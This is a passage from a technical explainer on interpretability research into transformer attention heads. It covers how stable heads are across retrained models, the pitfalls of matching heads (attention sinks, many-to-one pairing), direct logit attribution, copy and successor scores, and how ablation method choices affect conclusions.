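For P and Q this gives $2.47/\sqrt{2.48 \times 2.50} \approx 0.99$, and for P and R it gives $2.00/\sqrt{2.48 \times 3.00} \approx 0.73$, so Q is P's best match.

But 0.73 is a high score for two heads that attend to different places from the third token onward. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads have the same first row. For the second token, the previous token is also the first token. A perfect previous-token head and a perfect first-token head therefore agree on exactly these two rows, and their cosine on a prompt of $T$ tokens is $2/T$. That is 0.67 for three tokens, 0.40 for five and 0.04 for fifty.

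### 1,210 retrained models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, a preprint from February 2026, Bali, Stanley and colleagues used this method to test whether a model retrained from a different random start ends up with the same heads. They trained 13 designs with two optimisers each, and count the 26 combinations as separate architectures. Twelve of the designs have 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs. The thirteenth is the 12-layer design of GPT-2 small. They trained each of the smaller architectures 50 times and each 12-layer one five times, for a total of 1,210 models.

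For each architecture they chose one run, $m$, as the anchor and compared its heads with those of the other $N-1$ runs on a set $\mathcal{P}$ of 100 prompts. The stability of head $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \cos\!\big(A_i^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\big),$$

where $A_i^{m}(p)$ is the flattened attention pattern of head $i$ in run $m$ on prompt $p$, and $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of run $n$. The average over prompts comes before the maximum, so a head has to keep the same partner on all 100 prompts. ChatGPT wrote the prompts, which include bits of stories, dialogue, recipes and code.

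In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5 (counting from 1), then rose again in the last layers. The other deep models showed a similar dip, with the least stable layer between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. Allowing heads to match with heads in any layer raised the scores slightly but didn't change the trend. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, although middle-layer heads often had theirs in a neighbouring layer.

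Bali and colleagues cut 20 prompts to lengths from 5 to 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer, especially in the middle layers. They suggest that longer prompts allow more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the fall is probably arithmetic, since heads have little room to differ on the first few rows of the attention matrix, which make up much of the matrix for a short prompt. Either way, two stability scores are comparable only if the prompts had similar lengths.

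Heads were more stable with the AdamW optimiser than with standard Adam in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLPs. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, barely changed. Bali and colleagues had suspected that growing weights cause instability, because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability is negative in all 18 architectures with at least four layers, but ranges from −0.03 to −0.96. The correlations they list for two-layer models are meaningless, because two data points always give 1 or −1. The AdamW runs of the 12-layer model also used twice the learning rate of the Adam runs, so the smaller models give cleaner evidence for the effect of weight decay.

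### Whether the unstable heads matter

According to the preprint's abstract, unstable heads in deeper layers are more important than other heads in the same layer. If so, the heads that a model depends on most would be the hardest to find again in another run.

To test importance, Bali and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero in the anchor model and recorded how much perplexity rose on the 100 prompts. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with the heads' stability. A negative correlation means that the less stable heads matter more. Overall, the correlations became more negative with depth, but they describe them as "small and somewhat noisy". In a layer with eight heads, a correlation weaker than about 0.7 in either direction could easily be chance. Where nearly every head has a stability close to 1.0, as in the first layer of the 8-layer model, stability barely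 varies, so its correlation with importance means little. The trend is too weak to support the unqualified claim in the abstract.

Another limitation is that Bali and colleagues removed heads only from the anchor run, not their counterparts from the other runs. The results can therefore help show whether heads with close counterparts matter less, but not whether a head and its counterpart have the same causal role.

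### How the matching can mislead

Taking a maximum always returns a partner, even when no head in the other model does anything similar. The score should then be low, but how low depends on how alike the heads in that layer are. Bali and colleagues compared each head with the others in its own layer and found that heads resemble each other most in early and late layers and least in middle layers. Stability follows the same pattern across layers. If all the heads in a layer look alike, any of them will be a good match, so this resemblance may explain some of the high stability in early and late layers. They report the two curves separately and don't correct one for the other. A simple check would be to report how much higher the best match scores than the second best.

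Two heads can also be matched to the same partner. Suppose two heads in run 1 both score 0.95 with Q and 0.40 with R. The maximum gives both a stability of 0.95. If each head needs its own partner, one must be paired with R, and the average falls to 0.675. Bali and colleagues present the maximum as a way to avoid the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the best total score. Their method handles the arbitrary numbering of heads, but it doesn't give a one-to-one pairing. It is acceptable for checking whether some head in the other run attends in the same way, but it can overstate the similarity when the question is whether the two runs have the same set of heads.

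Merging two models requires a one-to-one pairing of their heads. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* pairs heads by correlating their outputs instead of their attention patterns. It first finds the best way to line up the features within each possible pair of heads, then finds the best set of pairs. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) uses the Hungarian algorithm with several distance measures and found that Euclidean distance gave the most consistent results.

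Attention sinks cause a worse problem, which Bali and colleagues do not discuss. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, give an example with three heads that divide their attention between a sink and two other tokens:

| Head | Sink | Token a | Token b | Cosine with p | Cosine with p, sink dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | – | – |
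| q | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| r | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.996 | 0.471 |

Heads p and q both put four times as much attention on token a as on token b, and r does the reverse. Yet r matches p better than q does, because p and r put the same amount of attention on the sink. If we drop the sink and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, q matches p perfectly and r matches it poorly. When two heads both put at least 80% of their attention on the sink, the cosine between their rows is above 0.94, however the rest is distributed.

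This happens often in real models. Papamichalis and Ruane took 50,000 sets of three heads from each of ten models and asked which of two heads was closer to the third. With cosine similarity, dropping the sink reversed the answer in 36% of cases for GPT-2 small, 41% for Pythia 1B and 46% for Llama-3.2-1B, where 50% would be chance. They averaged each head's attention over positions and inputs before comparing, so the rates may differ for full attention matrices. Sinks are weaker in very small models. The first token gets 8% of the attention they measured in Pythia-70M and 68% in GPT-2 small, so among the retrained models the distortion is probably worst in the 12-layer ones.

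Dropping the sink is not always better, though. Papamichalis and Ruane also removed the 20% of heads that looked most redundant, those with the closest neighbours by Jensen–Shannon divergence. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 15.3 to 2,094 when the comparison included the sink and to 70.5 when it did not. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose from 20.4 to 33.4 with the sink and to 593 without it. If similar attention meant a similar function, removing one of two near-duplicates should do little harm, but in each model one version of the comparison selected heads whose removal greatly increased perplexity.

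Sinks might also explain why unstable heads seem to matter more in later layers. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating heads that attend strongly to the first token has very little effect on a multiple-choice knowledge test, particularly in deeper layers. These heads have similar attention patterns in every run, so they would count as stable and make the less stable heads in the same layers look important by comparison. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would only require recomputing the stability scores without the first column of each attention matrix.

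Two attention matrices can be compared cell by cell only if both models split the prompt into the same tokens. If one model splits a name into two tokens and the other keeps it whole, one matrix may be 11-by-11 and the other 10-by-10. Even matrices of the same size can refer to different pieces of text. Bali and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only retrained copies of one design, which share a tokenizer. To compare models from different families, researchers have to use only prompts that both models split identically, or add up the weights for the pieces of each word. They also have to drop the same-layer rule when the models differ in depth.

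### Six runs with different heads

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu tested what happens when heads picked in one run are removed in another, which the results above don't show. The test used the six runs of the 51-million-parameter model, which has 8 layers of 16 heads. Each run has its own random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The training data mixed simple stories with a retrieval task, in which the model has to recall a secret code given earlier in the text. All six runs learned the task. In each run, Xu picked the heads whose outputs gained the most variety during training.

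| Seed | Selected heads |
|---|---|
| 42 | L0H3, L0H6, L0H14, L0H15 |
| 271 | L6H1, L6H10, L7H9, L7H15 |
| 149 | L6H2, L6H5, L6H6, L6H7, L7H13 |
| 256 | L5H10, L6H2, L6H4, L7H6, L7H13 |
| 123 | L5H5, L6H5, L6H11, L7H2, L7H4, L7H13 |
| 314 | L5H7, L5H14, L5H15, L7H0, L7H5 |

Head numbers are arbitrary, so the three appearances of L7H13 are not evidence of a shared head. The layers are more informative. Seed 42's selected heads are all in layer 0, while those of the other five runs are in layers 5 to 7. A same-layer search for partners of seed 42's heads would therefore miss every head selected in the other runs.

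Xu then ablated the heads selected in seeds 42 and 271, each set in both models. The table gives accuracy on the retrieval task.

| Heads removed | Seed 271, step 2,000 | Seed 42, step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.526 | 0.843 |
| Seed 271's four heads | 0.273 | 0.838 |
| Seed 42's four heads | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 0.518 | 0.844 |

Removing seed 271's heads from seed 42 makes no difference. Seed 42 keeps an accuracy of 0.826 even after all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 are removed. But removing seed 42's heads from seed 271 does as much damage as removing seed 271's own.

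Xu contradicts this in a figure caption in the same preprint, writing that ablating one seed's heads in another seed's model has no effect for any pair of seeds. The caption is more likely to be wrong, because the table agrees with the discussion around it and Xu bases an argument on the asymmetry. The caption also gives seed 42's accuracy at step 4,000 as about 0.96, while the table gives 0.843. The preprint has cross-ablation tables for these two seeds only, so the claim about the other pairs relies on the figure.

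Xu concludes that both runs use L0H3, L0H6, L0H14 and L0H15 for retrieval and that seed 271 also recruits later heads. That would be a strange coincidence, since head numbers within a layer are arbitrary. Seed 271 may instead depend on layer 0 as a whole, so that removing any four heads from that layer would hurt performance. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the random heads Xu removed from seed 271 came from layers 6 and 7. Removing four random heads from layer 0 would have been the right control.

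Xu also suggests that the broader circuit generalises better, because seed 271 reached 0.66 on a harder version of the task and seed 42 only 0.33. However, seed 42 scored 0.939 on the harder version at step 800, so this ranking may depend on the training step.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), another small study, found a similar split. Models trained on sequences of brackets relied on attention in layer 1 to match distant pairs, but a model trained from one extra seed reached comparable accuracy with attention in layer 0.

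### From seeds to model families

Simple heads seem to recur more reliably than whole solutions to a task. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured previous-token attention in nine runs each of four Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At every size, strong previous-token attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The location of the heads varied more, and in the smallest model the strongest ones formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. When Trott scored heads differently, the timing result held but the location result changed. Trott ran no ablations, so it is unknown whether these heads do the same job in each run.

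Most comparisons between model families use one published run of each model. If Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B use different heads for a task, the cause may be the architecture, the training data or the random seed, and researchers can't tell which from one run of each. To attribute the difference to the family, they would need several runs of each model and a difference between families that is clearly larger than the difference between seeds. The Pythia models up to 410 million parameters have enough runs, but the comparison would also need several runs of the other family's model.

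A match between single runs shows that both families can produce that kind of head. A missing match is weak evidence about the family, because a run with another seed might have the head, perhaps in another layer. Researchers have to repeat the search and the ablation in every run they want to make a claim about, including a second run of the model they started with.

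## Checking what a candidate head writes

Pattern scores and matrix comparisons measure where a head attends, but not what it writes. A screen for name-movers would therefore also select negative name-movers, which lower the logit of "Mary" instead of raising it. The two kinds of head differ in their OV circuits, which researchers can check without ablating anything. The check that takes the least compute reuses the run that produced the attention patterns.

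### Direct logit attribution

Apart from a final normalisation, the logit of a token $y$ is the dot product of the last residual vector with $u_y$, the token's unembedding direction. Since every head adds its output to the residual stream, it also adds its own share to the logit. Direct logit attribution computes that share from the head's output $o$ at the last position:

$$\mathrm{DLA}(y) = \frac{o \cdot u_y}{\sigma},$$

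where $\sigma$ is the factor by which the final layer norm divides the residual stream in an ordinary run. For IOI, the useful quantity is $\mathrm{DLA}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{DLA}(\text{John})$, the head's direct contribution to the logit difference.

Suppose the unembedding directions are (1, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1) for "John", and $\sigma$ is 1. Two heads, P and N, both put 0.6 of their attention on "Mary", 0.1 on "John" and 0.3 on the first token. Neither head writes anything from the first token. P's OV circuit writes (5, 0) from "Mary" and (0, 5) from "John", so P's output is 0.6 × (5, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 5) = (3, 0.5). N's OV circuit writes the same vectors with their signs reversed.

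| | Head P | Head N |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to "Mary", "John", first token | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Output | (3, 0.5) | (−3, −0.5) |
| Contribution to the "Mary" logit | +3 | −3 |
| Contribution to the "John" logit | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Contribution to the logit difference | +2.5 | −2.5 |

The attention patterns of heads P and N have a cosine similarity of 1, and Xu's name-mover score is 0.6/0.1 = 6 for both. If the outputs of the model's other components stay the same, ablating P lowers the logit difference by 2.5, ablating N raises it by 2.5, and ablating both leaves it unchanged. A set of candidates chosen by pattern can therefore seem to have no effect when ablated together, because the effects of its members cancel out. Checking the sign of each head's contribution first lets a researcher ablate the two kinds separately.

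Wang and colleagues used this projection to test whether the name-movers copy what they attend to. Over 500 prompts, the correlation between a head's attention to a name and its output in that name's direction was above 0.81. They left out the layer norm because approximating it was complicated and gave similar results. Skipping the division by $\sigma$ can't change the sign of a contribution, but it makes the sizes of contributions harder to compare between prompts.

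### The copy score

Direct logit attribution depends on the prompt. A head that copies names perfectly contributes nothing on a prompt where it attends to something else. The copy score of Wang and colleagues removes this dependence by assuming that the head attends to a single name and nothing else. For a name $t$ with residual vector $r_t$ after the first MLP, the calculation is

$$\ell_t = \mathrm{LN}(r_t W_{OV})\,W_U, \qquad \text{copy score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \mathbf{1}\big[\,t \text{ is among the top five tokens in } \ell_t\,\big],$$

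where LN is the final layer norm, the columns of $W_U$ are the unembedding directions, and $N$ is 1,000 samples.

The name-movers' scores above 95% come from this formula, and the negative name-movers' 98% comes from the same formula with $-W_{OV}$. Researchers need to compute both versions in every new model, including Pythia. A head that lowers a name's logit will rarely have that name in its top five, so on the ordinary score it looks like a head unrelated to names. Researchers call heads that lower the logit of a token they attend to copy-suppression heads.

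The score also ignores the size of the output. It counts only ranks, and the layer norm rescales the vector before the ranking, so a head that writes almost nothing can still score 100%. The score doesn't show whether the head ever attends to names, either. It is most useful alongside a pattern score and direct logit attribution, which address these two limitations.

### A weight test for successor heads

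The copy score is a special case of a more general test, in which the researcher says what a head should output for each input token and checks whether its weights produce it. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, applied this to heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "3" into "4". For a token $t$ with embedding $e_t$, they computed

$$\ell_t = \mathrm{MLP}_0(e_t)\,W_{OV}\,W_U,$$

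where $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP. The head passes on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. Its successor score is the share of tokens on which it passes, and a head that passes on more than half counts as a successor head.

The tokens come from eight sequences: the numbers 1 to 200, number words, ordinals, days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. The numbers 1 to 200 make up about two thirds of the list before adding variants such as a leading space, so a head that can increment only those might pass. The scores for each sequence therefore matter as much as the total. The test is also easier to pass because "Tuesday" has to score higher than the other days but not higher than words like "morning".

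Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, although GPT-2 Large has none. In Pythia-1.4B, L12H0 scores eight times as high as the next head. To check that the first MLP wasn't already producing the successor, they decoded its output without the successor head. Fewer than 1% of tokens gave the successor, and "first", for example, gave "time" instead of "second". They also used a harder test, Roman numerals, which they had left out of the list. The successor heads scored high on these in all the Pythia models they tried, which had at least a billion parameters each, but the original Llama-7B did poorly.

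The calculation needs no prompts and takes little time even for thousands of heads. But it shows only what a head would write if it attended to a number or a day. Testing whether the model relies on that head requires ablations on successor tasks.

### Scoring heads by their contribution to the answer

For names and weekdays, the researcher knows in advance what the head should write. When a model answers a question from the meaning of a long document, no fixed rule links the token that a head attends to with the token it should write. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, handle this case by splitting direct logit attribution by position. At the step where the model produces a correct answer token $y$, position $j$ contributes

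$$\phi_j = A_{t,j}\,(x_j W_{OV}) \cdot u_y,$$

where $t$ is the reading position and $x_j$ is the vector that the head reads at $j$. They leave out the final normalisation here too.

Their test, NoLiMa, hides a statement (the "needle") in 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of other text and asks a question that the model can answer only by understanding the statement. For a needle of $m$ tokens in a context of $N$ tokens, the score is

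$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{m}{N-m}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j,$$

averaged over all correct answer tokens in the prompts that the model answers well enough. The second term is the contribution expected from an average stretch of other text as long as the needle. In an example with made-up but typical numbers, the needle has 12 tokens out of 3,000 and adds 4.7 to the answer's logit, while the remaining 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total. An average stretch of 12 other tokens adds 12/2,988 × 58.3 = 0.23, so $S$ is about 4.5. Plain direct logit attribution would report a total of 63 and hide the fact that most of it came from outside the needle.

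Gema and colleagues tested the method on six models: Qwen3 (8B, 14B and 32B), Gemma-3 (12B and 27B) and OLMo-3.1 (32B). They compared it with the usual detector for retrieval heads, which credits a head when the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token the model generates. That detector suits literal copying, and its top head scores 0.97 on a literal test but only 0.03 on NoLiMa.

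They then ablated the highest-scoring heads and measured ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Qwen3-8B scores 0.401 before ablation.

| How the heads were chosen | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Same contrast, attention only | – | 0.148 |
| Token matching on a literal test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
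| Token matching on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating 50 heads chosen by Logit-Contribution Scoring brought ROUGE-L close to zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B, while ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Simple arithmetic and recall of facts from training stayed near their normal levels, so the model doesn't need the chosen heads for everything it does.

The attention-only row is the fairest comparison, because it uses the same formula with $A_{t,j}$ in place of $\phi_j$. Including what the heads write clearly helped in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, but made little difference in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1. In Gemma-3-27B the attention-only score did better: ablating its top 20 heads reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for Logit-Contribution Scoring. Gema and colleagues conclude that including the output mainly makes the selection more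 reliable across models. The results support this conclusion, although the comparison with token matching suggests a larger benefit.

The ablation tests a head's output only indirectly, because it replaces the head's query with an average query from 50 prompts and leaves the OV circuit unchanged. The head still writes something, but the text at the current position no longer affects where it attends. The experiment therefore shows that these heads have to attend to the right place, but it doesn't show that the model needs the particular thing they write.

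Ablating the 50 lowest-scoring heads as a control hardly affects retrieval, but this result is also harder to interpret than it seems. All 50 heads have negative scores. Gema and colleagues describe them as heads that support the answer from outside the needle, and conclude that removing support for the answer isn't enough to break retrieval. But a head that attends to the needle and writes against the answer, as a negative name-mover would, also gets a negative score. If many of the 50 are of that kind, the control removes opposition to the answer as well as support for it. Reporting the two terms of $S$ separately would show how many are.

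### Heads that match by meaning

Checking outputs can also help to find heads that a pattern score misses. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic for viewing a head's attention and output on a broad sample of text, and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5. One of the tool's measures is an induction score computed on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. It averages a head's attention over the cases where a token recurs and is followed by the same token as before.

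Induction heads in the model's early layers mostly copy literally, but those in the middle layers often match tokens that are related rather than identical. One of these heads matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. Other heads match opposites, family relations such as "aunt" and "uncle", words across languages, or the first items of two lists. The induction score counts only matches between identical tokens, so it misses these.

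Luger and colleagues traced the rhyming head's behaviour to features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that represent recognisable properties. In the QK circuit, a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched one for a line break after an "ee" sound. In the OV circuit, the head copied the line break, as a literal induction head would. A copying test that ignores attention might therefore find this head even though the induction score misses its rhymes. Luger and colleagues did not run such a test. Copying alone wouldn't distinguish an induction head from a name-mover, so a researcher would still have to check where the head attends.

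Two induction heads can also differ in how many matching tokens they need. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared L5H1 and L5H5 in GPT-2 small. With one matching token before the target, L5H5 had an induction score of 0.7, while L5H1 stayed below 0.3 and passed 0.7 only with longer matches. Both would therefore look like ordinary induction heads on a long repeated block of random tokens. The researchers then took real text with at least two matching tokens and changed a token so that only one match remained. L5H1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but L5H5 kept a score of 0.43.

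### Heads with several jobs

Kissane and colleagues also surveyed all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's output into a sum of a few features, and used the weights to work out which heads write each feature. If $d_{i,k}$ is the part of feature $i$'s direction that belongs to head $k$, that head's share of the feature is

$$\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

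For each head, they read examples of the ten features with the largest shares. They found all ten closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs.

They confirmed this for L10H2 without using the autoencoders. They wrote prompts for two unrelated tasks, repeating a digit (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and continuing a web link after "pic.twitter.com/", and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Ablating L10H2 had the largest effect on both tasks. L10H2 is also one of the backup name-movers in the IOI circuit, which neither task would have revealed.

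The 90% is a rough estimate because it relies on human judgement about whether ten features are related, the autoencoders reconstruct the layers imperfectly, and the figure depends on how broadly one defines a job. Luger and colleagues point out that such autoencoders split copying into many features, one for each thing a head can copy, although a single description might cover them all.

Earlier work studied an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps to keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broad text, the same head also links the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776, and links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. The description of the year behaviour also turned out to be incomplete. When researchers varied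 the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later years. They don't explain the cut-off.

One head was known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to copy whatever earlier content the model has marked as relevant, including the label in a sentiment task or the next speaker in a dialogue, and its activations form one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues think the head probably does one general job, but they aren't fully convinced, partly because they have no description of that job precise enough to test.

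L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B shows why the weight test can't replace a check on ordinary text. Gould and colleagues ran the model on 128 passages and found where the head's direct contribution improved next-token prediction. The name "successor head" is accurate for L12H0, but succession accounted for only 38% of the improvement. Completing acronyms, copying earlier tokens, and predicting items further along a sequence than the immediate successor together accounted for about a third. The remaining 29% fitted none of these categories.

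### Effects through later layers

Direct logit attribution and the weight tests cover only the direct path from a head to the output. In the IOI circuit, 13 of the 26 heads (the previous-token, duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads) affect the output through other heads. A low score on these checks is therefore no evidence that a head is unimportant.

In IOI, for example, Wang and colleagues knew that the induction heads help to supply the position signal but not what the signal contains. Kissane and colleagues found features in layers 5 and 6 that record whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". To test this, they replaced both layers' attention outputs at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. When they changed the names, their positions and the distance between the two mentions, but kept the first mention on the same side of "and",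 the model retained 93% of the logit difference, relative to zeroing those outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. This information matters because the S-inhibition heads read it, and projecting it onto the unembedding direction of "Mary" would not show that.

A head can also influence the answer by changing where a later head attends. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from places to things that don't belong with them. In a text about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Nothing about the word itself would explain this, but an earlier head had read information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity and written it at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

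Gema and colleagues point out that the direct path leaves out what later layers do to a head's output. Later heads can amplify or cancel it, and an MLP can turn an output unrelated to the answer into one that supports it. Their score may therefore favour heads near the output, which have fewer layers after them. In Qwen3-8B, the ten best combinations of layer and key-value group (a set of heads that share keys and values) are in layers 29 to 34 of 36. As a check, they used a tuned lens, a learned linear map that estimates how the remaining layers will transform a vector. In Gemma-3-27B, most of the high-scoring heads were still in the later layers, but two heads in layer 11 that the direct score had missed also scored highly. Because the lens is linear, it still can't capture what the MLPs do.

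Patching captures all of these effects. For each head, Gema and colleagues ran a prompt with the needle removed or scrambled, inserted that head's activation from a run with the needle intact, and measured how far the answer recovered. The top heads again tended to be in late layers, but only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the top ten from Logit-Contribution Scoring. Some of the disagreement may come from patching, which can undervalue a head when several heads do the same work. Gema and colleagues recommend treating the top heads as jointly rather than individually important. Patching also takes about a hundred times as much compute, because it needs an extra run for every head on every prompt.

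Gould and colleagues tried to separate L12H0's effect through the direct path from its effect through later layers. Succession made up 38% of the improvement through the direct path but 6.5% of the improvement through later layers, which they take as some evidence that later layers matter little for succession. However, these percentages are shares of different totals, so if the total improvement through later layers were large, 6.5% of it could still be substantial.

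A head that makes a large direct contribution may still be unnecessary, because other heads may take over when it is ablated, as the backup heads do for the name-movers.

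## Ablating candidates against matched controls

Attention patterns and outputs show what a candidate head does. To test whether the model depends on that head, researchers ablate it and measure how the model's answers change. The size of the change depends on what replaces the head's output, what they measure and how many heads they remove at once. The change is also hard to interpret without ablating other heads for comparison, because removing those might do the same damage.

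### What to put in the head's place

The simplest ablation replaces a head's output with zero. Wang and colleagues decided against this for the IOI circuit because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on the head's average output. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every prompt, it carries no information about the prompt, but the later layers were trained with that vector present. Zeroing removes both the constant and the varying parts of the output, so it can make such a head look essential. Wang and colleagues also found that zeroing gave noisy results.

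Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many prompts, which keeps the constant part. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit of every name, whatever the prompt, and another 0.2 to the right name. With made-up values for the other logits, and no reaction from later layers, the two ablations give:

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 15.2 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 3.2 | "Mary" |
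| Zero | 10.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 | "the" |
| Mean | 15.0 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 | "Mary" |

The head's information about this prompt contributes 0.2, and mean ablation removes only that contribution. Zeroing the head also removes its general boost to names, so the model answers "the". Someone looking only at top-1 accuracy would conclude that the head picks out Mary.

Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the averaged prompts, so the choice of prompts matters. An average over IOI prompts would preserve the signal that a name is repeated, which the circuit needs. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar intact. In the later IOI comparison, Xu used the average over the batch. If that batch is the 500 IOI prompts, this ablation removes less information than the original did. *Spectral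 Probe-Circuits* zeroes the heads instead, so its effect sizes are not directly comparable with Xu's.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output from another prompt. The new output is one the head could normally produce, but it may be wrong for the current prompt. For example, an S-inhibition head's output from a prompt with the names in the other order would steer the name-movers' attention away from Mary. The logit difference can then fall further than it would if the signal were missing.

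*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeated the test of ablating everything outside the IOI circuit, using different ablation methods. Resampling whole heads gave the circuit systematically lower scores than mean-ablating them. The difference was not statistically significant when the experimenters ablated the connections between components instead. The score under mean ablation also rose with the number of prompts in the average. The 87% that the IOI circuit kept in the original study is therefore specific to one way of ablating the rest of the model.

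Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose searching for the constant that does the least damage. If $L(x,a)$ is the loss on prompt $x$ with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $L(x)$ is the ordinary loss, the importance of the head is

$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} = \min_a\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x)\big].$$

Zero and the overall mean are both constants, so neither can give a smaller increase in loss than $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$. Zero ablation overstates the head's importance by the difference between its loss increase and $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$. Averaging over resampled outputs can't give a smaller increase either, provided they are drawn independently of the prompt. However, each head or group of heads needs its own search.

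An ablation can also remove only the attention pattern. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) leaves the OV circuit intact but makes a head attend equally to the current position and every earlier one, so that at position $i$, counting from zero, each gets a weight of $1/(i+1)$. This tests whether the head's effect depends on where it attends, which is close to what a pattern match implies. But equal attention isn't neutral in IOI, because the prompt contains "John" twice and "Mary" once. A name-mover with equal attention would copy roughly twice as much of "John" as of "Mary" and so favour the wrong answer.

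The choice between zeroing and averaging doesn't always change the conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated circuits for six tasks in five models by zeroing, then repeated the experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions. Researchers who match heads across models can do the same for their main results, though this requires a second set of runs.

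### What to measure

Top-1 accuracy changes only when a different token becomes the most likely, so it misses an ablation that only lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. In OLMoE, for instance, removing the S-inhibition candidates cut the IOI logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 but left top-1 accuracy almost unchanged. The logit difference compares only two tokens, so it doesn't show the model's switch to "the" in the example above.

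OLMoE also shows why both measures are needed. Xu found that the model gives Mary a higher logit than John on 99.6% of IOI prompts but has a top-1 accuracy of only 58.6%, because words that aren't names often outrank both names. An ablation that happens to lower the logits of those words can raise top-1 accuracy without changing how the model handles the names.

Loss on ordinary text measures how badly the model predicts that text, so it shows whether an ablation has damaged the model in general. The clearest example is seed 42, one of the six runs of the 51-million-parameter model that learned to recall a secret code. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports all three measures below for this run at step 4,000, using zero ablation. The harder retrieval test has longer gaps and distracting tokens.

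| Heads removed | Retrieval accuracy | Harder retrieval | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.221 | 1.706 |
| L0H3 | 0.831 | 0.217 | 1.712 |
| L0H6 | 0.807 | 0.210 | 1.740 |
| L0H14 | 0.772 | 0.181 | 1.715 |
| L0H15 | 0.596 | 0.179 | 1.725 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.129 | 1.823 |
| Control: L0H0, L0H1, L0H5, L0H7 | 0.847 | 0.340 | 1.802 |
| Random set in layer 0 | 0.831 | 0.204 | 1.754 |
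| All 16 heads in layer 0 | 0.129 | 0.132 | 3.963 |

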